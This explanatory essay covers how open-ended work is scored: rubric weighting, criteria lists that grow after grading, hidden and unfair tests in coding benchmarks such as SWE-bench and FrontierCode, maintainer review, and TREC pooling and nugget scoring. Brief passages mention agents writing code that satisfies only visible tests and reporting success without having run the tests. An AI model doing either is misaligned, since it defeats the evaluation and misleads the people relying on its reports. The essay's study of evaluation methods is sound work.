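# Evaluating open-ended tasks when the success criteria must be discovered

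## What a score means when the list of requirements is incomplete

Evaluating a piece of work means comparing it with its requirements. For many tasks, these are known before anyone starts. For example, a sum has a right answer, and a bolt has to fit its thread. For open-ended tasks, such as writing a research report, a program or a plan, neither the person asking nor the worker can list beforehand everything that would make the result good. The evaluator (the person or AI agent who decides what to check and judges the result) therefore has to work out the requirements as well as apply them, and often notices a requirement only when a result fails to meet it. Much of the recent research on this problem concerns AI systems, whose developers want scores for long reports and whole programs.

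Suppose a public library asks two designers for a leaflet that helps its members borrow e-books. The task definition is that request as it stands on a given day. A criterion is one statement about the result that an evaluator can judge as met, not met or sometimes partly met, such as "the leaflet gives the address of the online catalogue". The acceptance criteria are the ones a leaflet must meet before the library counts the job as done. The test space is everything that anyone could reasonably check about a leaflet, and any actual list covers only part of it.

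### Fixed checks

Continuous integration (CI) is a well-established way for software teams to judge work against a list. *Continuous Integration* (2024), by the software developer Martin Fowler, defines it as a practice in which every member of a team merges changes into the shared code at least daily, and an automated build, tests included, verifies each merge. *Continuous integration*, from the engineers' association IEEE, describes a server that monitors the shared code and, at each new change, fetches the code, compiles it, runs the tests and publishes a pass or fail status. Fowler writes that "99.9% green is still red" (green marks a passing test), so a build that fails even one test gets no partial credit.

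A test in such a suite is a fixed check that someone writes before the work it judges, and the server runs it unchanged on every result. Developers usually write the tests for a new feature alongside the feature, so the check is fixed for later changes more than for the first one. As long as nobody edits the suite, a pass in July means the same thing as it did in March. But suites grow. When a bug turns up in a released product, the teams Fowler describes in *Self Testing Code* (2014) write a test that exposes the bug before fixing it, and they treat the bug as a failure of the tests as much as of the code.

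Writing a fixed check requires deciding beforehand what "correct" means. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900. This is right, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but the tester has to know that rule to judge the output. In software testing, the oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining a reliable one.

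The calendar determines the correct behaviour for leap years, but most software has no standard that clear. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the common assumption that each system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users may differ about what behaviour is correct. As a practical solution, it lets the person who wrote the code change decide. This works tolerably for a bug fix but less well for a leaflet that several thousand people will use.

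### Rubrics and the usual formula

For open-ended work, evaluators usually replace the test suite with a rubric, a list of criteria that are usually weighted. Often a language model, called a judge model, decides whether a result meets each criterion. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example for agents that search the web and write long reports. It has 101 tasks with 20 to 43 criteria each. People wrote all the criteria and gave each one a weight between −5 and 5.

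A judge model does not remove the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal classify "LLM as a judge" as a way to produce verdicts, not as a source of their authority. The verdict may rest on a written specification, on criteria that a person supplied, or only on what the model absorbed in training. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle reaches its verdict without a specification. When there is a rubric, the authority comes from the people who wrote it. Even if a judge model applied the rubric perfectly, the score would not show whether the output meets a requirement that the rubric omits.

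The usual score is the weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, who use such scores as training rewards, write it in this form:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $z_j$ is 1 if the result meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Sharma and colleagues use the same formula and also allow 0.5 for a criterion that a result partly meets. The denominator depends only on the list of criteria, so it is the same for every result.

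A negative weight belongs to a criterion that describes a fault, such as "the leaflet gives a wrong telephone number". A judge can misread such a criterion, because "met" means that the fault is present; *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) states this explicitly in its instructions to judge models. The denominator is the maximum possible total, which includes only the positive weights because, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains, the best possible result has none of the faults. Suppose there are ten criteria of weight 1 and one fault of weight −2. A leaflet that meets eight of the ten and has the fault scores (8 − 2)/10, or 60%. A leaflet that meets only one and has the fault scores (1 − 2)/10, or −10%. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, deliberately keeps such negative scores because an answer that is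 wrong and adds fabrications misleads the reader, which is worse than being no help.

### What happens when the list grows

Suppose the library's evaluator starts with ten criteria of equal weight. Leaflet A meets eight and leaflet B meets seven. The evaluator then watches some members try to borrow a book using each leaflet, and sees where they get stuck. Neither the request nor the list mentioned what to do without a library card, which devices work, how to return a book early, what happens when a loan runs out, or whom to ring when the login fails. The evaluator adds these as five new criteria, of which A meets one and B meets four.

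| | First ten criteria | Five found later | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Leaflet B | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 5 (80%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |

A's score falls by 20 points, B's rises by about 3, and their order reverses, although neither leaflet has changed. A meets one of the new criteria, which adds one to its total, but the denominator grew by five. With positive weights, adding criteria raises a score when the result meets a larger share of the new criteria than of the old ones, and lowers it when the share is smaller.

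Now suppose that the evaluator scored A in spring, on ten criteria, and B in autumn, after the list had grown to fifteen. The library's records would show 80% for A and 73% for B, and the library would print the wrong leaflet because it compared scores from different lists. No calculation can correct the 80%, because A's score on the full list could be anywhere from 53% (8 of 15) to 87% (13 of 15), depending on how many of the five new criteria it meets, and B's 73% falls inside that range. Someone has to check A against the new criteria, or compare both leaflets on the original ten, which would be valid but narrower.

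Going back takes less work than it may seem, since the verdicts on unchanged criteria still hold. Zhang and colleagues rejudge every answer in the comparison, but only on the criteria whose wording has changed, and reuse the other verdicts.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined τ²-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated customer-service conversations. One release changed the criteria for 14 of its 50 airline tasks. When Liu regraded 800 stored conversations under the new criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and two models swapped places. A reader who compares a regraded file with one graded under the old criteria is, as Liu puts it, "comparing two instruments".

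Rescoring can go wrong. For four telecom files, the τ²-bench program did not detect how the conversations had been conducted and rebuilt the simulated world without the customer's tools. The scores dropped by 59 to 82 points, and the program reported no error. Liu recommends that every score be reported with the version of the grader that produced it, and that anyone who re-grades a leaderboard publish the changes for each task.

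*UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks agents to repair real software faults, and rescored the existing entries. This changed 18 of 44 rankings on the Lite version and 11 of 45 on the Verified version. *UTBoost* also replaced the program that reads the test output, so missing tests do not account for all of these changes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) similarly ran extra tests on repairs that had already passed, and measured how far scores fell and how well the ranking held. A SWE-bench repair must pass every test, so an extra test can lower a score but never raise it. Under a rubric like the leaflet's, a longer list of requirements can also raise a score, as it did for B.

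### How much the new criteria should count

The reversal in the leaflet example depends heavily on the equal weights. Equal weighting is the common choice for rubric-based judges, according to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026). Here it gives the five new criteria a third of the total score. If their share is *k* instead, A's lead over B in percentage points is 10(1 − *k*) − 60*k*, or 10 − 70*k*, so B overtakes A once *k* passes one seventh. If the library thinks the five new criteria make up a tenth of what matters in a leaflet, A still wins, by 74% to 71%.

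If every line in a list of requirements counts equally, an evaluator who finds one new requirement and writes it as five separate lines accidentally gives it five times the weight. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark for financial spreadsheets with 129 criteria, prevents this by fixing the weight of each category of criteria. Adding checks to a category then divides its weight among more checks without increasing the total. Somebody still has to choose the category weights, and the paper acknowledges that its constants were set by judgment.

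The weights that experts assign are also open to question. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with a panel's opinion of which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, the weights tended to give more credit to criteria the panel considered less essential. The panel consisted of five expert characters played by a language model, so the finding shows that the experts and a model disagreed, but does not prove that the experts were wrong.

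A simple test exposes many additions that check nothing new. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) requires a model proposing a new criterion to make sure that a response could fail it while passing all the current ones. If every requirement already has a criterion, the model may only split an existing criterion that combines several requirements. Even so, far more candidates will pass this test than anyone wants to mark. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) treats finding candidate criteria and choosing a usable list as separate problems, and identifies choosing as the bottleneck for language models. A usable rubric is therefore always a selection from the possible criteria, so finding another thing to check is not enough reason to add it.

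### Finding a requirement, rereading one and changing the task

From the start, the library had wanted a leaflet that met all five extra criteria, though nobody had said so. If the evaluator had arrived at those criteria in some other way, the scores would still have been 60% and 73%, but they might have been unfair to the designer of leaflet A.

When evaluators discover a requirement that the task's purpose already implied, adding it to the rubric corrects the measurement without changing the task. Aich and colleagues list "missing criteria" among the ways a rubric can fail. In their example, someone requests a 200-word email with a subject line, but graders mark it only on tone and grammar. The same correction works when a requirement is unstated but obvious to anyone who thinks about the purpose. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested AI agents on requests with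 such unstated requirements. For example, someone who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose active projects or files without a backup.

They also set conditions that make such a test fair. For each scenario, two independent experts checked that the agent could discover the requirement without arbitrary tricks, that the expectation was shared rather than peculiar to the scenario's author, and that the pass condition was objective. The best of 16 models met every criterion in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. Ordinary requests are probably easier than that figure suggests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter threw out every scenario that all their trial models passed.

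Even when discoveries are honest, an evaluator can mistake a feature of one result for a requirement. If the evaluator reads leaflet B, likes its diagram and adds "includes a diagram" to the list, the other leaflet is judged against a feature copied from B. B's score of four out of five would then be little evidence of its quality. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics, guards against this by turning an omission into a criterion only if any valid answer, whatever its approach, would be incomplete without it. By that test, a diagram is not required, but an explanation of what to do without a library card is, at least if the library lends to people who don't have one yet.

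Reinterpreting an existing criterion changes what counts as meeting it, but not the number of criteria in the score's denominator. For "Explains how to install the app", a grader might at first accept a single sentence and later require separate steps for each kind of phone. This can happen even to careful graders through criteria drift, in which looking at results changes an evaluator's criteria. The effect on scores can be sizeable. When Sharma and colleagues counted partly met criteria as unmet, the score of Google's research agent fell from 67.7% to 61.5% on the same reports, although the three agents they compared kept their order. They had good reason to prefer the stricter reading, because judge models' grades matched human graders' much more closely under it.

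A new reading of the request is fair if the original wording allowed it and the evaluator applies it to every result, including those already marked. It is unfair if the evaluator applies it only to later results, or if it requires more than the request supports, a fault that Aich and colleagues call "rigid". Either way, a designer who asked beforehand and was told that one sentence would be enough has a justified complaint.

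If the library decides in autumn that the leaflet should also appear in Polish, it has changed the task, because no reading of the spring request includes that requirement. The library is free to do this, but it owes the designers notice and a chance to revise. If it marks the spring leaflets down for having no Polish text and calls the result their score on the original job, it is judging them against a requirement that wasn't part of that job. Scoring them on the new list can still help show which one needs less work now, provided the library labels the score that way.

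The boundaries are not always sharp. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics and trained a simple classifier to recognise the damage. It named the right fault 75% of the time, and one of the two pairs it confused most often was "rigid" and "misaligned" (grading the wrong objective). Large print would be a hard case for the library, because the request mentions members but not their eyesight. If a third of the members are over seventy and the designers had the membership figures, they could have found this requirement, so the omission can fairly count against them. If the library learned of the problem only from complaints after delivery, the leaflet still needs larger print, but the library should pay for the revision.

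## Code that passes its tests and is still not acceptable

With software, as with the library's leaflet, an evaluator has to decide which unstated requirements the worker should have worked out. This question is easier to study in software because a computer can run many of the checks, and open-source projects publish both their code and their decisions about which changes to accept.

In 2026 a developer who audits coding benchmarks asked GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to write a minimal version of git. Git is the program most software teams use to record successive versions of their files. It keeps them in a repository, a project folder together with its history. Committing a file saves its current state in that history, and checking out an earlier version restores the old files. The developer had OpenAI's coding tool Codex write some simple tests that GPT-5 mini could not see,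 and GPT-5 mini's program passed them.

The developer looked more closely and found four problems. Two broke written instructions about what the "checkout" and "diff" commands should do, so the remedy was to add tests for them. The third looked like a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the program let users commit and modify files outside the repository. This is a serious fault, because restoring an old version of a project could overwrite something elsewhere on the computer, but no instruction had forbidden it.

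As an auditor, the developer thought a hidden test for this would be too strict, because it would penalise the agent for something the instructions never mentioned. Adding a line to the instructions would fix that, but the same argument applies to every other side effect and edge case, and a task that lists them all measures only whether an agent can follow instructions and write the code. A useful programmer thinks of such things without being told. The developer therefore advised benchmark authors to leave requirements that a human programmer would find obvious out of the instructions, and to see which ones agents miss.

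Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that asks for a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions describe what the hidden tests compare, list features that the agent can leave out, and set a target of 5,000 times the original's speed. A fully specified task can still be hard, and few programmers would find this one easy. But its score doesn't reflect the ability to work out requirements that the instructions don't state.

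The request was for a small copy of git, and the real git refuses to add a file from outside the repository. A hidden test for this behavior would seem to meet Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's conditions for fairness, because the expectation is widely shared, the result is objective, and any agent that knows how git behaves can discover the requirement.

The developer later ran a stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, "a couple times" with an updated set of tests. It did better than GPT-5 mini on average, but 75% of its runs still let files outside the repository through. A 75% result requires at least four runs, and three failures in exactly four would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The fault is clearly not limited to small models, but the 75% is not reliable enough to quote as a measured rate. Both models are also now several releases old.

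### Letting the agent find out

A reader of the experiment proposed a middle way. The agent would get a short request like the ones programmers usually receive, and a second language model, the "manager", would get a longer version with detailed requirements. The agent could question the manager, which would answer only if its version covered the point. The evaluator could also count the questions and favour agents that needed fewer. The reader noted that the manager might reveal more than the agent asked for, and that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a message contains one question or several.

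This would remove most of the unfairness, since an agent that missed a requirement could have asked about it. The agent would still have to suspect there was something to ask, which is arguably the right thing to measure. But a manager can't help with a requirement that its own instructions omit, and the repository boundary was such a requirement until the developer looked closely at a finished program.

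ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives agents a different way to discover the requirements. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the agent receives a working program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way. The documentation covers only part of that behaviour, and four leading agents spent 23 to 34% of their actions running the original to see what it did. Fixed tests then grade the copy. Since the original must also pass every test, the agent can in principle discover each requirement by experiment. This method would have suited the git task well, but it doesn't work for software that has no original to copy. The nearest equivalent there is for the worker and evaluator to agree on criteria before coding starts.

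### What reviewers found in code that had passed

In open-source projects, contributors submit changes as pull requests (PRs). A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, either merges the change into the main code or asks for revisions. The August 2025 *Research Update* from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with this kind of review.

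An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks, 15 from stdlib-js, a large JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours each on average. METR graded the agent's code with hidden tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. The code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

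Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other weaknesses such as verbose or brittle code. One also got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that these four needed 26 minutes of repair on average, which is less than the 42-minute average for all 15 but still about a third of the time a human had needed to do the whole task.

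These faults escaped for different reasons. A reader has to judge documentation, but ordinary tools can detect formatting errors, and many projects run such tools on every change. The tests missed the formatting errors only because they were limited to checking what the code did.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is no longer a current model, and the reviewers in that study did not maintain the projects. METR's larger study, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), had actual maintainers review the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for fairness. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of the patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

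METR also gave the maintainers human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not solve the reported problem.

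METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. But each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the share that maintainers would reject today may well be different.

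### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject code that works. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. Its patch must pass hidden tests that came with the human fix. OpenAI organised the screening of the tasks, and AI companies had used the benchmark for their headline scores since 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same.

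OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. The audit covered only these difficult tasks, but even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed, well above the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

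In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to fix a tool that ignores declared types when it draws diagrams of Python programs. The original fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. The bug report doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that calls its helper anything else fails before any test runs.

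In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single fault in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The human patch fixed three faults, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault but not the other two.

A hidden test for the repository boundary would also check something the instructions omit, but a careful worker who considered what a version-control program is for could infer that it should stay inside its own repository. In the other two cases, nobody could deduce that a helper must be called `get_annotation`, or tell from a report about one fault that the grader expects repairs to two more.

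Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. The projects are public and models train on public code, so a test that depends on an unguessable name partly measures what the model has memorized. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions.

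OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, and AI agents under human supervision counted 200. OpenAI calls a task underspecified if it has hidden requirements that are "not reasonably inferable", which can cause good solutions to fail. To judge this, the investigating agents could read the surrounding code, which often resolves an apparent ambiguity. The audit also found tests that were too weak and could pass incomplete solutions. In 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault that engineers named most often.

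METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, spread over 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one task. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's much higher figure. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could fail a correct solution, while METR counted failed patches that were good enough to merge. A patch that fails an unfair test can also have real faults, in which case METR wouldn't count it.

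Tests that depend on hidden names can make an agent much more likely to fail. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) found that 25 of the 98 graded milestones in the SWE-Milestone benchmark contain a test that depends on a name or path the agent could neither read nor infer. The parts of a program with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, versus 48.4% for comparable parts without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the agents' ranking but shifted scores within individual projects.

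The problem also seems avoidable. In four other benchmarks, Ding found such gaps in a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but in almost none of the tasks that people had written or screened to match the tests.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark around whether a project's maintainer would merge the code. Version 2.0, released in October 2026, largely keeps the method that *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) described for the first version. Maintainers create tasks from their own projects and write the criteria, marking as blockers those that a change must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including minor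 ones such as readability.

The instructions are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, but they come with the project's general rules on testing and style, so an agent starts with roughly the information a human contributor would have.

Much of the grading still consists of fixed checks. The grader runs tests, builds the project, and checks its formatting and which files the agent changed. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes on faulty code hasn't detected the fault. For complex tasks with many valid solutions, a language model first adapts the reference tests to the names and wording that the agent chose. This deals with the `get_annotation` problem, but a bad alteration could hide a real fault. Judge models assess qualities such as readability.

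One task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to standard error, the stream programs use for messages about problems. The agent has to use it for every warning in the project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently called the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the stream. The printed text is the same either way, so comparing outputs would not reveal the mistake. But if a developer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there, and the rest will still go to the screen. Correct use of the function is a blocker.

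Version 2.0 has 43% more blockers and puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. Thoroughness criteria test requirements that the instructions don't state but that an agent should be able to infer from them and the existing code. For example, when a reported bug also exists in a closely related part of the code, a thorough agent fixes it in both places.

The proviso depends on someone's judgment, and a maintainer with years in a project may find things obvious that a newcomer could not work out. Lu and colleagues describe several precautions. Each task's author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. The author also tries to make a deliberately incomplete solution pass. Cognition's researchers solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

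Cognition published these scores with the release, with each model at its best reasoning setting:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
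| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The table does not include the newer model that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced in November. These figures are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge, because a solution that clears every blocker can still lose points on minor criteria. The newer tasks are larger and the criteria stricter, so the drop from version 1.1 doesn't mean that the models got worse. The gap between the first and last models in the table grew from about 10 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

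Even code a project has merged may not meet these criteria. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, often because reviewers found edge cases that the original missed. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole in the accepted code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

### What fixed checks are good for

Using maintainers' judgment takes a lot of time. The first version of FrontierCode had 150 tasks, each of which took more than 40 hours of skilled work, for a total of over 6,000 hours. Ordinary tests can come straight from a project's history. METR points out that they also run quickly and that anyone can reuse them on a new system without human review.

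Fixed checks are also consistent. A sound test gives the same result for the same patch every time, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. Because the checks exist before the work starts, nobody can adjust them afterwards to suit a favoured result. If the worker can see them, the worker also knows in advance what counts as done. Most benchmarks hide their tests, though, because an agent that can see a test may write code that satisfies only that test.

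Fixed checks suit any requirement that someone can state precisely and a program can observe. In software, these include whether existing features still work, whether the project builds, whether the code follows the formatting rules and how fast it runs. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from Berkeley, removes the key code from 48 published computer science papers and asks agents to write something better. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the deleted code serves as the reference and already runs on the workloads from the paper. Claude Opus 5.5 beat it in 28 cases. A maintainer might still dislike the winning code, but the comparison only measures performance.

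Many aspects of an agent's conduct are just as easy to check. *How to Arbitrarily Increase the Difficulty of Agent Evaluation Sets* recommends using code rather than judge models for questions such as whether an agent ran the tests before reporting success, or used a tool that the task prohibits. It also recommends running a scripted solution that is known to be correct. If that solution scores below 100%, the task or the scorer is broken. This would not have exposed the fault in the `get_annotation` test, because the original human fix passes that test. Finding the fault takes a second correct solution, written differently.

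Fixed checks work poorly for documentation, readability and design, because good solutions vary too much to describe them all beforehand. They also don't cover work beyond the code. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models real tasks from a research group's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. People find some failures only when they review a real-world trial afterwards. It also took a person to find the git fault, but it is easy to automate a check that tries to commit a file from outside the repository and fails the program if it accepts the file.

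## Search-engine tests and the estimation of what has not been found

The developer who found the fault in the git program couldn't tell how many other faults had gone unnoticed. People who test search engines have worked on a simpler form of this problem for decades. They know the criterion, which is whether a document is relevant to a question, but don't know how many documents in the collection meet it.

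Testers need to know how many relevant documents a collection holds to calculate recall, the share of those documents that a search engine finds. If the engine returns 40 relevant documents, recall is 80% if the collection holds 50 relevant documents, but only 20% if it holds 200. Testers can count the 40 by reading the results, but to be sure of the total they would have to read the whole collection.

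### Pooling

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992, compares search engines on shared collections that are too large for people to read in full. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that relevant documents are so rare that a random sample small enough to read would probably contain none. But search engines are designed to rank relevant documents first, so the top results from many different engines should together contain most of them. Collecting and judging those top results is called pooling.

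*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how relevance was judged for the TREC-8 collection of 1999, which had about 525,000 documents, mostly news, and 50 search topics. Research groups submitted 129 runs, each containing one system's ranked results for every topic. For each topic, the organisers merged the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs into a pool of 1,046 to 2,992 documents. An assessor read everything in the pool and marked a document as relevant if any part of it was. Documents outside the pool counted as irrelevant, although nobody had read them.

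For TREC-8, assessors read about 0.3% of the collection for each topic and found 4,728 relevant documents across all topics. "Recall" on TREC-8 therefore means the share of those 4,728 documents that a system retrieves.

### What the pools miss

Zobel's *How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (1998) examined earlier TREC results and concluded that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, so recall figures were too high. The ranking of the systems still seemed reliable. A likely reason, given in NIST's slide on this research, *Incompleteness*, is that the missing documents were concentrated in certain topics but spread fairly evenly across systems, so no system lost much more than the others.

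Zobel also devised a test of whether a pool is fair to newcomers. It removes the relevant documents that only one group contributed and rescores that group's runs, as if the group had not taken part. On TREC-8, this hardly changed the scores of automatic runs. It changed the scores of manual runs more, in which people had reworded queries or read through results, because those runs had contributed most of the relevant documents that only one group found.

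That test can only use systems that existed when the organisers built the pool. Sceptics suspected that neural search engines, which can match a document that shares few words with the query, would find relevant documents that the systems of the 1990s had missed, and would get no credit for them. Voorhees and colleagues tested this with five new runs, three of them neural, and 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. The runs' top 50 results contained 3,842 documents that nobody had judged. New assessors judged only 158 of them relevant, and none for 18 of the topics.

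When Voorhees and colleagues rescored all 134 runs against the longer list, only about 30 of the 8,911 possible pairs changed order. The best run's score fell from 0.469 to 0.459, just as leaflet A's score fell when its list grew. Rankings on single topics were less stable. On one topic, the assessors added four relevant documents to the 28 already known, and a neural run rose 53 places although its score was still close to zero.

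In another, less reassuring experiment from the same study, Voorhees and colleagues removed the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed and checked how many the neural runs and the remaining automatic runs could recover. These runs recovered fewer than 100. Without the manual searches in 1999, about a fifth of the known relevant documents would have been missing, and these neural systems would not have revealed the gap. The neural systems were not tuned for this collection, and two did worse than a keyword search, so better ones might have recovered more. The ranking hardly changed even with a fifth of the documents removed. A list can therefore be good enough to choose between two leaflets and still omit many of the faults in both.

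Relevant documents missing from the pool can still change the rankings, however. In 2005 TREC built another collection from about a million news articles and pooled the top 55 results from each of 50 runs. One run took its search terms from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It contributed 405 relevant documents that none of the other 49 runs had found. Without them in the pool, its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. The other runs mostly favoured documents containing the words of the topic's title. In a large collection, such documents can fill the pool, leaving little room for relevant documents that use other words.

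*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) repeated the newcomer test with a language model as the assessor. For each of six families of search models in turn, it removed the documents that only that family had contributed. This reversed the order of ten pairs of systems on a collection of COVID-19 research and eight on one of financial questions, but only one on a third collection and none on a fourth, where the families' results overlapped more. The paper's remedy is to judge a newcomer's unread documents whenever one joins, which is the same remedy as checking leaflet A against the five new criteria. This removed all 19 reversals, but that was almost guaranteed, because reversals were counted against the ranking with those documents judged.

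In legal, patent and medical searches, recall itself matters, and people estimate it from random samples. These estimates can be very imprecise. If a search leaves 500,000 documents unread and a random sample of 1,000 of them contains nothing relevant, the unread documents could still include up to about 1,500 relevant ones, at 95% confidence. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, found that the usual method of calculating a confidence interval for recall was unreliable in many circumstances.

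### Facts as the unit

Many search tools now write an answer instead of listing documents, and recent TREC tracks score these answers by the facts they contain, which evaluators call nuggets. *NuggetIndex* (2026) traces the method to TREC's older question-answering tracks and points out that an answer gets credit for a fact regardless of wording.

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes an automated version, AutoNuggetizer. A language model receives the question and a set of documents, lists the nuggets it finds in them, and labels each one "vital" or "okay". It then judges whether a system's answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The simplest score, which *Insider Knowledge* (2026) uses, is the number of nuggets the answer covers divided by the number on the list. As with pooling, the denominator depends on an earlier search.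 If a true and useful fact appears in none of the documents the model read, an answer gets no credit for including it.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) tested the method on TREC's 2024 track for generated answers. Automatic scores agreed better with human evaluation when the model only matched nuggets to answers than when it also wrote the nuggets. Part of that advantage probably comes from using the same list as the human evaluators, which makes agreement easier. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator with limited time should work on the list and leave the matching to a model.

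Unlike documents, facts don't come as ready-made units, so somebody has to decide where one ends and the next begins. "Loans last 21 days and members can renew them once" could be one nugget or two. *RAVine* (2025) groups similar nuggets and has a model merge each group, which helps control the length of the list. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) also includes "avoid" nuggets for wrong or off-topic statements, which work like negative weights in a rubric.

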